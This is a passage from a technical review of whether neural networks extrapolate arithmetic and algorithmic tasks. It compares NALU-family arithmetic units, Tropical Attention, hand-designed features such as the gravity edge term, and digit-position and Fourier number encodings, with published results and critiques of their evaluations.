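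The reply is right that none of these networks extrapolates without supplied structure, but it is weaker as a defense of building in each task's own nonlinearities. The nonlinear parts of decimal addition are finding the last digit of a column's total and determining whether the total exceeds 9. The controller learned both from 250 recorded runs, with neither built in. The same kind of controller, with different numbers of symbols and states, also learned multiplication and universal simulation, which a GNN with minimum aggregation could not do. Universal simulation is a partial exception because its designers added three marker symbols that let the head jump between places on the grid.

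The more serious weakness of the third view is its training data. Someone has to write the expert program that produces the recorded runs, and that person, like someone who writes hints, must already have the algorithm. Hiding the expert's internal states makes the network's task harder but doesn't reduce the designer's work. The controller also copies the expert's inefficiency. It takes 50 million steps to compute a 5,000-digit sum, or about 10,000 steps per column, because the head keeps traveling back and forth between the two numbers.

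Some tasks, such as Xu and colleagues' gravity experiment, provide only inputs and outcomes, with no recorded actions to learn from. The Neural GPU had to learn arithmetic from the same kind of data, and researchers discovered its failures on long carries only by deliberately testing such cases.

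## Does building the operation into the network work? Arithmetic units and max-plus attention

Arithmetic units have an operation such as multiplication built in, so training only has to find which inputs it applies to. They learn from inputs and answers alone, without the recorded steps that the third view relies on. They therefore directly test the first view, that a network containing the right nonlinearity should stay correct on larger numbers than those it was trained on.

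### The neural accumulator and the NALU

An ordinary linear layer can add, but nothing stops it from settling on 0.97 of one number plus 1.02 of another. Trask and colleagues therefore designed the neural accumulator, a linear layer whose weights tend towards −1, 0 and 1. Each output then adds some inputs, subtracts others and ignores the rest. Every weight W comes from two trained numbers, Ŵ and M̂:

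W = tanh(Ŵ) · σ(M̂)

Tanh levels off at −1 and 1, and the sigmoid σ levels off at 0 and 1, so W changes little once it gets close to −1, 0 or 1.

The Neural Arithmetic Logic Unit (NALU) adds a second path that applies the same weights to logarithms. For an input list x, it computes

a = W · x

m = exp(W · log(|x| + ε))

y = g · a + (1 − g) · m, where g = σ(G · x)

The small constant ε prevents taking the logarithm of zero. In the path m, a weight of 1 multiplies by an input, −1 divides by it and 0.5 takes its square root. The gate g, with its own trained weights G, switches between the two paths.

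On a scale where an untrained network scores 100 and lower is better, the NALU scored 0.0 outside the training range on addition, subtraction, multiplication, squares and square roots. It did worse on division, scoring 0.7 when all the numbers arrived at once and above 999 when they arrived one by one.

Trask and colleagues also trained networks to count how often each digit occurred in a sequence of ten handwritten digits. On sequences of 1,000 digits, an LSTM's counts were off by an average of 198.5, compared with 3.3 for a network with a neural accumulator. Some error was unavoidable because the network misread a little under 1% of single digits.

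### Why a weight of 0.99 is not good enough

Suppose training leaves both weights at 0.99 instead of 1. The addition path then returns 0.99 · (a + b), while the multiplication path returns (a · b)^0.99.

| Calculation | True answer | Answer with weights of 0.99 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 13 | 12.87 | 1.0% |
| 6,000 + 7,000 | 13,000 | 12,870 | 1.0% |
| 6 × 7 | 42 | 40.5 | 3.7% |
| 6,000 × 7,000 | 42,000,000 | 35,200,000 | 16.1% |

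The sum is always 1% too low, but the product's percentage error grows with the numbers, because the exponential turns an error in the logarithm into a factor that multiplies the result. If the training numbers lie between 1 and 2, no product exceeds 4 and the error stays below 1.4%. The NALU meets the condition that Xu and colleagues set for multiplying positive numbers, since suitable weights make it correct apart from ε. Their condition does not specify how close training must get to those weights.

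*iNALU* (2020), which describes an improved NALU, gives an example in which the loss inside the training range was a poor guide to the loss outside it. After ten passes through the data, one network had a loss of 0.0006 inside the range and 4.5 × 10¹¹ outside it. Five more passes lowered the loss inside the range to 0.00008 but raised the loss outside it to 8.8 × 10¹⁴. When those five passes included a penalty that pushed the weights towards −1, 0 and 1, the losses fell to about 10⁻¹³ inside the range and 10⁻¹¹ outside it.

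### Negative numbers, the gate and inputs near zero

The multiplication path discards the signs of its inputs, and its output is an exponential, which is always positive. It therefore gives 6 for −2 × 3, and training cannot correct this.

The gate can select the wrong operation even for addition, because its value depends on the input. *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (Mistry, Farrahi and Hare, 2021) repeats an example from the iNALU work. The gate should select addition for both 2 + 2 and −2 + −2, but reversing the signs of the inputs changes its value from 0.99 to 0.01, which selects multiplication.

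Madsen and Johansen (2020), in *Neural Arithmetic Units*, found that the gate also trains poorly. Both paths improve early in training, then the gate moves towards one of them, seemingly at random. If it settles on the wrong path, the right one stops receiving a training signal.

Division makes training unstable. An input of zero with a weight of −1 produces 1/ε, which is 10 million if ε is 10⁻⁷. Networks usually start with hidden values near zero and weights of both signs, so training begins close to this case. Madsen and Johansen found that allowing division also makes multiplication harder to learn.

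They measured the combined effect on the function (x₁ + x₂) · (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄), training each kind of network from 100 random starts. A run counted as a success only if its error outside the training range was below that of a network whose addition weights were each wrong by 0.00001. The multiplication path alone succeeded in 13% of runs, the NALU in 26% and their replacement in 94%.

These figures are compatible with the NALU's perfect scores. Madsen and Johansen's earlier *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance* (2019) got results consistent with the original ones, but found that the NALU can need many attempts, especially for multiplication and division. Mistry and colleagues add that the original scale makes every network look better than it is, because it compares each one with an untrained network, whose error is usually very large.

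### Repairs

The Neural Addition Unit (NAU) of Madsen and Johansen is a linear layer with weights limited to the range from −1 to 1. Late in training, a penalty pushes each weight towards −1, 0 or 1. Their Neural Multiplication Unit (NMU) drops the logarithm and multiplies directly:

z = product over all inputs i of (Wᵢ · xᵢ + 1 − Wᵢ), with each Wᵢ between 0 and 1

In the NMU, an input with weight 1 is multiplied in unchanged, and an input with weight 0 is replaced by 1. Negative inputs keep their signs, and zeros don't make the output extremely large. With weights of 0.99, the NMU's answer for 6,000 × 7,000 is 2% too low, and this percentage error does not keep growing as the numbers get larger.

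The NMU is more sensitive than the NALU to inputs that it should ignore. If an irrelevant input of 6,000 has a weight of 0.01 instead of 0, the NMU's answer becomes 61 times too large. The same error in the NALU's multiplication path adds only 9%. The penalty therefore has to push the NMU's weights very close to 0 or 1.

The NMU cannot divide, and Madsen and Johansen did not solve the gating problem. In their networks, the designer decides which layer adds and which multiplies.

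Heim, Pevný and Šmídl (2020), in *Neural Power Units*, kept the logarithm but used its complex version, in which log(−2) = log 2 + iπ. The real part of the exponential then restores the sign. For −2 × 3 it is

exp(log 2 + log 3) · cos(π) = −6

Their Neural Power Unit (NPU) also has a relevance gate, which can turn an input into 1 before the multiplication. Without the gate, an irrelevant input near zero makes the whole product nearly zero, and the other weights stop receiving a useful training signal.

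The NPU can learn any power, so it has no penalty pushing its exponents towards whole numbers. Heim and colleagues fitted the Real NPU, a simpler version without imaginary weights, to a simulated epidemic in a population of 100. The infection rate was proportional to I^0.5 · S^0.5, where I is the number of infectious people and S the number who could still catch the disease. The best network found exponents of 0.62 and 0.57, and most runs had trouble converging. If I and S were both ten times larger, the true rate would be 10 times higher, but the learned rate would be 15.5 times higher.

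### The shared benchmark

Results from different papers were hard to compare, even on supposedly the same task. Some experiments used 100 random starts and others 10, and "division" meant a/b in some and 1/a in others. Mistry and colleagues therefore built a simpler benchmark. Each unit receives two numbers and learns one operation, with 25 random starts for each of nine training ranges. For example, a unit trained on numbers from 1 to 2 is tested on numbers from 2 to 6. The rule for success is as strict as Madsen and Johansen's.

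Curry (2025), in *The Domain Mixed Unit*, later ran a new unit, the DMU, on the same tasks. These are the success rates averaged over the nine ranges, with a dash where the benchmark did not test a unit on that operation:

| Unit | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NALU | 46% | 14% | 24% | 0% |
| iNALU | 100% | 88% | 66% | 36% |
| NAU (addition, subtraction) and NMU (multiplication) | 100% | 100% | 94% | – |
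| NPU | – | – | 29% | 23% |
| Real NPU | – | – | 26% | 38% |
| DMU | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The averages combine very different results from different ranges. The iNALU learned to multiply in all 25 runs when the training numbers lay between 1 and 2, but in only one run when they lay between 0.1 and 0.2. All the NMU's failures came from two negative ranges, −2 to −1 and −1.2 to −1.1, although the weights that make it multiply exactly are the same for every range.

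Mistry and colleagues then made the task harder by adding irrelevant inputs. With eight of them, the NAU no longer added reliably when the training numbers lay between 1.1 and 1.2 or between −1.2 and −1.1. Numbers within either range differ by less than 10%, so using the wrong input barely changes the answer. This is probably why training did not reliably identify the right ones.

The DMU has a perfect record over 900 runs because it has very little to learn. Like the NALU, it has one path for ordinary numbers and one for logarithms, but Curry fixed the roles of the two inputs in advance. One version always adds them, which gives a sum on the ordinary path and a product on the logarithmic path. The other always subtracts them, which gives a difference or a quotient. Training sets only the two gate values that mix the paths. Curry reports that the unit converged much less often when it also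 had to learn the inputs' roles.

Even the fixed version needed a sharpened gate for one negative range, because a mix of 20% addition and 80% multiplication already approximated multiplication well there. The printed formulas add the inputs' absolute values, which would turn −2 + −1 into 3, so the code Curry tested must differ from them.

*IGC* (Dietz and Klakow, 2025) builds an emulated calculator into a Llama language model. After fine-tuning, the model solved 98% to 99% of the problems in the BigBench Arithmetic benchmark, including multiplication, without writing out intermediate steps. The calculator's operations are fixed, so the model only has to learn when to use it and which numbers to pass to it.

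### Softmax weakens as inputs grow

Many algorithms need a maximum or a minimum rather than a product. GNNs can take one in their aggregation, but ordinary attention computes a weighted average. The softmax function turns the items' scores e₁, …, eₙ into weights:

weight of item i = exp(eᵢ/θ) / (exp(e₁/θ) + … + exp(eₙ/θ))

A lower temperature θ concentrates more of the weight on the highest score. But every item gets some weight, so a fixed lead counts for less among more items, as in the case for hard attention. Suppose θ is 1 and the right item leads all the others, which are tied, by 5 points:

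| Number of items | Weight of the right item |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.955 |
| 64 | 0.702 |
| 256 | 0.368 |
| 1,024 | 0.127 |
| 16,384 | 0.009 |

To keep a weight of 0.955 among 1,024 items, the gap would have to grow from 5 to about 10.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that this weakening is unavoidable. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, no weight can exceed exp(δ/θ)/n. In a Transformer with a finite vocabulary and a fixed number of layers, δ has an upper bound that does not depend on n. The weights therefore shrink towards zero as n grows, in every attention head that covers the whole input.

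They also measured δ in Google's Gemma 2B model on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. δ averaged 5.7 across the model's heads, so no token can get more than about 7% of the weight in a typical head. The head with the widest spread had a δ of 14.8, so the limit has no effect on that head until the input reaches about 2.6 million tokens.

In their simplest experiment, a network with one attention head had to find the item with the highest priority in a set and name its class. After training on sets of at most 16 items, it was right 98.6% of the time at 16 items, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384. Guessing among the ten classes would give about 10%. Lowering the temperature when the attention weights were too spread out raised accuracy at 1,024 items to only 57.7%.

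### Attention in max-plus arithmetic

Hashemi and colleagues replaced the weighted average with a maximum. Their Tropical Attention uses the max-plus semiring, a number system in which the maximum plays the role of addition and ordinary addition plays the role of multiplication. The distributive law still holds, since

a + max(b, c) = max(a + b, a + c)

Dynamic programming is linear in this system. Bellman-Ford takes minimums, but with negative distances D = −d its update becomes

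D[u] = max over neighbours v of (D[v] − w(v,u))

This is a weighted sum in max-plus terms, so one round of the algorithm is a matrix multiplication. In the third round of the four-town example, town T computes max(−5, −1 − 5, −3 − 1) = −4, which gives the correct distance of 4.

The layer works in five steps.

1. It takes the logarithm of each positive input and subtracts a trained constant. Inputs of zero or below become −∞, which plays the role of zero in max-plus arithmetic.
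2. It computes a query q, a key k and a value v for each item with max-plus matrix multiplications, whose weights are trained.
3. It scores each pair of items by how much their query and key differ, using S = −(max(q − k) − min(q − k)). If q = (0, −1, −4) and k = (0, −2, −3), the differences are 0, 1 and −1, and the score is −2.
4. Each item i takes the maximum over all items j of S[i,j] + v[j].
5. An exponential converts the result back to ordinary numbers.

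An item that loses the comparison in step 4 contributes nothing, whether there are 7 such items or 1,023.

Hashemi and colleagues prove that for any acyclic graph with N nodes and fixed edge lengths, a network with T layers and N heads per layer can reproduce T rounds of dynamic programming exactly. Their proof constructs a separate network for each graph, rather than one that works on every graph.

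The logarithm in step 1 also causes a problem. Adding a constant to log x and then taking the exponential multiplies x by a factor, so on raw inputs the layer compares scaled distances instead of distances plus road lengths. For the layer to run Bellman-Ford, the ordinary layers before it would have to turn each distance d into exp(d), which is the kind of nonlinear step that ReLU networks do not extrapolate.

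### Eleven tasks

Hashemi and colleagues trained small Transformers with one layer and two heads on eleven algorithmic tasks, using inputs of 8 elements. To test size shift, they used lists of 64 elements and graphs of 16 nodes. To test value shift, they kept the input size the same and changed the range of the numbers. In the knapsack tasks, for example, values and weights ran from 1 to 10 in training and from 11 to 21 in the test. The baselines were ordinary softmax attention and the adaptive version by Veličković and colleagues, which adjusts its temperature.

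Six tasks have numerical answers. These are the mean squared errors, so lower is better:

| Task | Size shift: softmax | Size shift: adaptive | Size shift: tropical | Value shift: softmax | Value shift: adaptive | Value shift: tropical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced partition | 13.48 | 4.19 | 0.25 | 34.45 | 5.35 | 5.80 |
| Bin packing | 136.50 | 129.82 | 95.36 | 0.56 | 24.81 | 0.20 |
| Floyd-Warshall | 37.57 | 38.09 | 20.08 | 81.44 | 58.17 | 59.41 |
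| Fractional knapsack | 125 | 118 | 117 | 394 | 309 | 168 |
| 0–1 knapsack | 41 | 37 | 24 | 32 | 45 | 23 |
| Minimum coin change | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.21 |

For the other five tasks, the measure is the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false answers and is 100% for a perfect network:

| Task | Size shift: softmax | Size shift: adaptive | Size shift: tropical | Value shift: softmax | Value shift: adaptive | Value shift: tropical |
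|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 45% | 49% | 95% | 21% | 21% | 34% |
| Quickselect | 3% | 17% | 68% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| Connected components | 40% | 52% | 71% | 82% | 65% | 85% |
| Subset sum | 18% | 30% | 80% | 30% | 38% | 72% |
| 3SUM | 81% | 80% | 82% | 28% | 30% | 25% |

Tropical Attention had the best result on every task under size shift, sometimes by a wide margin, but its lead was negligible on the fractional knapsack and on 3SUM, where the network must determine whether any three numbers add up to a target. Under value shift, the adaptive softmax did slightly better than Tropical Attention on balanced partition and Floyd-Warshall, and both softmax versions did better on 3SUM. For connected components, value shift changed the number of edges in the graphs, not the size of any number.

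Floyd-Warshall finds the shortest route between every pair of nodes using only additions and minimums, so it should suit max-plus arithmetic best. Yet a mean squared error of 20 means a typical error of about 4.5, when single roads are between 1 and 15 long. Two heads and one layer are far fewer than the proof uses, and the logarithm may cause part of the error. The tables don't show the spread across random starts, so small differences between the methods may not mean much.

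### Representable or reachable

A network that contains the right operation can still fail for two reasons. Sometimes no setting of its weights solves the task, which is why the NALU cannot compute −2 × 3. In other cases the right weights exist but training does not find them, as when the NMU fails to learn products of numbers between −1.2 and −1.1.

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) comes closest to separating the two. Mohsenvand retrained the softmax network that finds the highest-priority item and examined its scores. The scores rose with priority, but each class had its own small offset, between 0.0019 and 0.0060 of the priority range. These offsets hardly matter among 16 items. Among 4,096 items spread evenly over the range, neighbouring priorities are only about 0.0002 apart, so an item's class can determine whether it scores highest. Switching to a hard maximum after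 training therefore helped only a little.

A second network compared priorities directly inside the layer. For each item, it counted the competing items with higher priority, then picked the item with a count of zero. During training this count was soft, meaning that a competing item could count as a fraction.

| Network, tested on 4,096 items | Soft selection | Hard selection, same weights |
|---|---|---|
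| Learned priority scores | 17.6% | 36.3% |
| Comparisons inside the layer | 42% | at least 99.96% |

In the second network, training had found the right comparisons, but the soft count caused errors on large sets. When Mohsenvand used hard comparisons and counts from the start of training, the network was right on at least 99.95% of sets of up to 16,384 items in all ten runs, each with a different random start.

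Mohsenvand found both kinds of failure on other tasks. He proved that no weights let his layer decide whether certain systems of parity equations have a solution, and the trained network gave the same answer for solvable and unsolvable systems. The layer's type of operation is enough for the optimal search tree, a dynamic-programming task, but gradient descent did not find the right way to apply it. An exhaustive search through small programs built from such operations found a correct one using 200 training inputs, though Mohsenvand designed the set of programs knowing the answer.

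The successful networks left little for training to find. In the DMU, training had to choose between two paths, and in the NAU, it had to select the inputs to a fixed operation. Mohsenvand's comparison network did not need exact weights, because a hard comparison gives the same result if its inputs are slightly wrong. Training became unreliable when it had to find the inputs, the operation and the exact weights together.

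An experiment could separate the two causes by testing one architecture under three conditions:

- **Exact weights:** the researcher sets the weights by hand, without any training.
- **Disturbed weights:** training starts from the exact weights plus random noise, which increases from run to run.
- **Random weights:** training starts as it normally does.

If the hand-set network fails on large inputs, the problem is in the architecture. If it succeeds, the amount of noise that training can correct measures how hard the solution is to reach. Every condition should include irrelevant inputs, since otherwise perfect units failed when these were added. *Learning Division with Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (2021) tests division with and without them.

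Tropical Attention on Floyd-Warshall would be a good first case, with as many layers and heads as the proof requires. The proof gives weights for any fixed graph without cycles, but the first view is right only if training from a random start can find a single network that works on all graphs.

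## Does building it into the inputs work? Hand-designed features and number encodings

Arithmetic units and Tropical Attention put the nonlinear operation inside the network. The other route that Xu and colleagues propose is to transform the inputs, splitting the true function f into

f(x) = g(h(x))

where an ordinary program computes the fixed transformation h, and the network learns only g. If h contains all the nonlinear operations, g is linear, and a ReLU network has a chance of extrapolating it. To multiply, for example, a designer could take logarithms before the network starts, instead of inside it as the NALU does.

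The split works only if the nonlinear operation applies to the raw inputs. In Bellman-Ford, the minimum applies to distances that the algorithm computes along the way, so an input transformation would have to solve the whole problem to supply it. The method suits gravity better because the force between two stars depends only on their masses and positions, which are inputs.

### The gravity experiment

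The n-body problem is to predict how several bodies move under one another's gravity. In Xu and colleagues' version, a GNN predicts each star's velocity a short time step dt later (0.001 seconds, for example). If V[u] is the velocity of star u, x[u] its position and m[u] its mass, then

new V[u] ≈ V[u] + dt · C · sum over other stars v of m[v] · (x[v] − x[u]) / distance³

where C is a constant. The arrow x[v] − x[u] is as long as the distance between the stars, so dividing by the cube leaves a pull that falls with the square of the distance.

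Ignoring the gravitational constant, a star of mass 8 exerts a force of 8/2² = 2 at distance 2 and 8/4² = 0.5 at distance 4. The force curve has slope −2 at distance 2. A network trained only on distances up to 2 that extrapolates in a straight line predicts 2 − 2 · 2 = −2 at distance 4, meaning the star would push other stars away.

The first version of the network received each star's mass, position and velocity, and the edges between stars carried only zeros. The GNN computed

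output[u] = MLP₂(sum over other stars v of MLP₁(star v, star u, w(u,v)))

so MLP₁ had to learn the product and the inverse cube by itself. In the second version, each edge carried the finished term:

w(u,v) = m[v] · (x[v] − x[u]) / distance³

This adds no information, since the masses and positions were already inputs, but it makes the new velocity a linear function, V[u] plus a constant times the sum of the w's. MLP₁ only has to scale w and pass on V[u], and MLP₂ can return the sum unchanged.

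| | Training | Distance test | Mass test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between any two stars | at least 30 m | 1 to 20 m | at least 30 m |
| Mass of the central star | 100 kg | 100 kg | 200 kg |
| Masses of the other stars | 0.02 to 9 kg | 0.02 to 9 kg | 0.04 to 18 kg |
| Examples | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

With the original inputs, the network did not extrapolate well to unseen distances or masses. The added feature lowered the error on both and made less difference inside the training range.

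The experiment supports the first view, but the network had little to learn. The inputs already contained Newton's law, so it only had to learn one constant and copy the current velocity. The score is also a lenient test of whether the network learned the force, because velocity barely changes in a 0.001-second step. On a circular orbit of radius 10 m, a star would have to move at 100 metres per second for its velocity to change by 1% in that time.

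The trained weights would also fail with more stars. A star's own velocity reaches the output only through its messages. If there are always three stars, each receives two messages, and each message can carry half the velocity. With a fourth star, each would receive three messages, and the network would output 1.5 times the correct velocity before accounting for gravity. Xu and colleagues kept the number of stars fixed, so their tests could not reveal this.

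### Wrong transforms and singular ones

The gravity feature is exactly right, but if a designer gets the exponent wrong, the network has to learn the correction. The table shows three networks that have all learned the pull of the star of mass 8 correctly around distance 2. Away from that distance, each network's prediction is linear in the input it receives.

| Distance | True force | Receives distance | Receives 8/distance | Receives 8/distance² |
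|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | −2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 5 | 14 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 5.8 | 78 | 800 |

The feature 8/distance helps, but the network still has to square it. The network can approximate the square well inside the training range, so a low training error does not show that the feature is right. Only data from outside that range can distinguish the last two columns, and a designer who has such data could train on it.

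Even the right feature grows without limit as distance approaches zero, so small input errors there cause large errors in the feature. If a measurement puts a star 10 cm too close, the feature is 0.7% too large at 30 m and 23% too large at 1 m. Physics simulations usually handle this by adding a small constant to the squared distance, which keeps the force finite but makes the transform slightly wrong. With a constant of 0.01, the force at 1 m is 1.5% too low. The closest test distance in Xu and colleagues' experiment was 1 m, so the results provide little evidence about near-collisions.

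### Marking each digit's place

A Transformer that reads a sum digit by digit never receives a large number as a single input, but it has to find the digits that belong in the same column. Attention by itself ignores order, so each token (here a digit or a sign) comes with a position vector. In *Position Coupling*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) prove that a one-layer Transformer without position vectors begins its answers to 12 + 3 and 21 + 3 with the same digit, and they calculate that it can get at most 6.2% of three-digit sums right.

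Ordinary position vectors encode each token's place in the sequence, counting from left to right. With this numbering, digits with the same place value are 5 places apart in 1234 + 1234 and 101 places apart in a sum of two 100-digit numbers. A network trained on short sums has had no examples with a gap that long.

In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) instead label each digit by its position within its number. They write the last digit first, so the units digit always gets label 1 and the tens digit label 2, in both summands and in the answer. They call these labels Abacus embeddings. Each label has its own trained vector, and training on 20-digit numbers would normally leave the vector for label 57 untrained. So during training they start the count at a random number between 1 and 100, which trains the vectors up to about label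 120.

Cho and colleagues independently developed nearly the same method, which they call position coupling. They pad the numbers with zeros and reverse only the answer. They also worked out how the labels help their trained networks. To find the hundreds digit of 653 + 049, one attention head reads the two hundreds digits, 6 and 0. The other head reads the tens digits, 5 and 4, and the answer's tens digit, 0. Since 5 + 4 is 9, a 0 in the answer means that the column added up to 10 and produced a carry. The hundreds digit is therefore 6 + 0 + 1 = 7.

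Each answer digit thus depends on five digits, regardless of the sum's length. The current column has 100 possible digit pairs and the previous column has 200 combinations of digits and carry, so there are only 20,000 possible cases. The labels provide the column alignment, and the network learns the digit sums and the carry.

McLeish and colleagues' networks got up to 99% of 100-digit sums right after one day of training on a single GPU, with 20 million sums of up to 20 digits. Cho and colleagues' networks reached a median accuracy above 95% over eight training runs on 70-digit sums after training on up to 10 digits, on 135-digit sums after training on up to 20, and on 200-digit sums, the longest tested, after training on up to 30. However, Cho and colleagues chose which version of each network to evaluate by its loss on 200-digit sums, so the extrapolation data influenced the result.

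These gains are large, though Papazov and colleagues describe such methods as highly but not perfectly accurate. At a constant error rate per digit, 99% accuracy on 100-digit numbers would fall to 37% on 10,000-digit numbers. Cho and colleagues prove that, with the right weights, a one-layer Transformer with two heads and vectors of only 37 entries can add numbers of up to 1,022 digits exactly. As with arithmetic units, the difficulty is finding such weights through training.

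### Where place labels stop helping

McLeish and colleagues also trained networks to sort up to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits. When the numbers grew to 30 digits, networks with Abacus embeddings sorted 68.6% of the lists correctly, compared with 55.3% for networks with FIRE, a general-purpose position encoding. When the lists grew to 30 numbers instead, the networks with Abacus embeddings sorted 9.7% correctly and those with FIRE 21.4%. Abacus embeddings label each digit's place, which helps in comparing long numbers, but they do not identify which number in the list a digit belongs to.

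For multiplication, their networks were nearly perfect on numbers of up to 15 digits, the longest in training, but not on longer ones. Cho and colleagues' method did extend to longer numbers when one of the two factors had only two digits. When both factors are long, a digit in the middle of the answer depends on many digits of each, and no single alignment lines them all up.

*Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) dealt with both problems by supplying more of the procedure. To add several numbers, the network writes out the running total after each one, so every step adds just two numbers. For 57 + 48 + 96 it writes 000, 750, 501 and 102, which are the totals 0, 57, 105 and 201 with their digits reversed. A second set of labels marks which number comes next. Even with the running totals, other position encodings failed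 completely at 13 numbers of 13 digits, while the two-level labels kept working far beyond that size. Multiplication needed a third set of labels. As in the grid experiments, the designer had to write out the intermediate steps, so the method changes more than the inputs.

### Numbers as dials

*FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2025) encodes a whole number as a single token. Its Fourier number embedding gives the network the sine and cosine of several angles. The first angle completes a turn every time the number increases by 10, the second every time it increases by 100, and so on. The design imitates features that pretrained language models develop on their own. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) studies these features across different kinds of model.

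Addition becomes a matter of turning dials:

| | Dial for 10 | Dial for 100 | Dial for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 372 | 0.2 turns | 0.72 turns | 0.372 turns |
| 158 | 0.8 turns | 0.58 turns | 0.158 turns |
| Sum, without whole turns | 0 | 0.30 turns | 0.530 turns |

The last row is the encoding of 530. Each dial depends only on the matching dials of the two inputs, so there are no carries. The remaining step is nonlinear because combining two angles from their sines and cosines requires multiplication. But sines and cosines always lie between −1 and 1, so the network can learn those products without extrapolating to larger values.

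Multiplication has no such shortcut. For 372 × 158 = 58,776, the dial for 100 should show 0.76 turns, because the product ends in 76. In principle, the two inputs' dials for 100 determine this, since 100 · 0.72 · 0.58 = 41.76. But if the first dial reads 0.721 instead of 0.72, the result is 41.82, and the last two digits become 82. The dial for a million would magnify such an error a million times. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) prove that at limited precision, a network has to read many dials to set a single one. In effect, it must recover the digits, multiply them, handle the carries and encode the result again.

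Kreitner and colleagues confirmed that the number encoding affects which operations are easy to learn, using small language models trained on 30 million problems per task. With Zhou and colleagues' encoding, the models learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division. Encoding the number's logarithm instead makes multiplication easy and addition hard. Kreitner and colleagues also tried giving the network both encodings and letting it select between them, but this did not work.

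The BitTokens encoding represents a number by the 64 bits a computer uses to store it, plus the bits of its reciprocal to help with division. It was nearly perfect on comparisons, addition, multiplication and division. But the test problems were sampled the same way as the training problems, so the results show that a network can learn these operations with the encoding, not that it can extrapolate.

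Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on sums of numbers with up to 6 digits, using a Fourier-style encoding and a separate output for the digits. The model got 99.5% of sums right at the training lengths, 58.3% at 7 and 8 digits, and 1.4% at 9 and 10. Without the encoding, it got 30.2% right at the training lengths and none right at longer lengths.

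The dials probably explain the collapse. The encoder has dials up to 10¹² by default, so it can represent ten-digit numbers. But numbers below a million turn the dial for 10¹⁰ by less than 0.04 degrees, so the network saw that dial move very little in training. Place labels avoid this problem because every column uses the same digit tokens, with the same vectors.

Abacus-style labels also did better in Barman and colleagues' tests, though far less well than in McLeish and colleagues' networks. Those networks were trained from scratch on arithmetic alone, whereas Barman and colleagues adapted a pretrained language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which still made errors at the training lengths.

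| Encoding | Study | Longest in training | Tested at | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abacus labels | McLeish and colleagues | 20 digits | 120 digits | at least 95% |
| Coupled positions | Cho and colleagues | 30 digits | 200 digits | median above 95% |
| Two-level labels and running totals | Cho and colleagues | 10 numbers of 10 digits | 30 numbers of 30 digits | median at least 90% |
| Three-level labels and written steps, multiplication | Cho and colleagues | 10 × 10 digits | 20 × 15 digits | median at least 78.6% |
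| Abacus-style labels, Qwen3-0.6B | Barman and colleagues | 20 digits | 23–24 digits | 34.2% |
| Fourier-style encoding, GPT-2 small | Barman and colleagues | 6 digits | 9–10 digits | 1.4% |

### Familiar range or learned rule

A feature can improve extrapolation by supplying the missing nonlinearity or by mapping unfamiliar inputs onto familiar ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that pretrained representations may do the latter. In that case the network only interpolates, and its success isn't evidence that it can handle inputs that the mapping leaves outside the training range.

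The simplest way to check whether a test requires extrapolation is to compare the feature's range in the training and test data. In the gravity experiment, the central star's feature never exceeds 100/30² = 0.11 in training. In the distance test it lies between 0.25 and 100, so the network had to extend the linear rule to values up to 900 times the training maximum. The mass test is much weaker evidence because many of its feature values fall within the training range. For example, a star of 200 kg at 60 m produces the same feature as one of 100 kg at 42 m.

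When the ranges overlap, a control can separate the effect of alignment from the effect of familiar position vectors. Cho and colleagues trained a network with ordinary left-to-right positions that started at a random number, so that every position vector it would need had been trained. It still failed on long sums, so familiar vectors were not enough and the alignment must have contributed. Familiar vectors are also necessary. When McLeish and colleagues lowered the largest random start from 100 to 75, 50 or 25, the length their networks could handle shrank with it.

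Another check is to replace the network with linear regression on the transformed inputs. This would work for gravity, which would show that the feature contains all the nonlinearity, but not for place labels, because the carry is a comparison. Place labels let the network do long addition by repeating familiar steps, which is closer to the third view's method than to a linear g.

The network may still not have learned those steps for every case. McLeish and colleagues drew 100 random sums for each pair of lengths, and random sums rarely contain the long carries that the Neural GPU got wrong. A stricter test would include sums such as 999…9 + 1 and all 20,000 combinations of neighbouring columns. It would also change the digits in distant columns and check that the answer digit stays the same, because attention covers the whole row and the labels don't force the network to ignore distant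 columns.

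## Can a network learn the representation itself?

When a task is split into f(x) = g(h(x)), a network might learn the transform h by pretraining on unlabelled examples that cover a wider range than the labelled ones. Xu and colleagues' main example is BERT, a Transformer that learns by filling in missing words. Models built on BERT cope better with unfamiliar kinds of text, perhaps because pretraining has taught them nonlinearities that hold beyond the range of the labelled examples. Xu and colleagues say their results suggest this explanation, but they did not test it.

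Their theory limits the proposal. If h is a ReLU network, it extrapolates linearly beyond the unlabelled data, so pretraining extends the range the network can handle but does not remove the limit. The unlabelled data must also contain some information about the right transform. A list of numbers up to 1,000 does not favour squares over cubes. Ordinary text might be more useful, because people use numbers in regular ways.

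Rocha and colleagues claim that a person supplied the structure in every successful case. A learned transform would be an exception. A network that handles rotated inputs exactly does so because its designer chose the group of rotations. A Hamiltonian network conserves energy exactly because its designer built in the form of the equations of motion, while the energy function is fitted. Making the network bigger enlarges only the fitted part. Rocha and colleagues also argue that pretraining is not an exception, because the vocabulary a system learns from experience depends on its training tasks, which a person chose.

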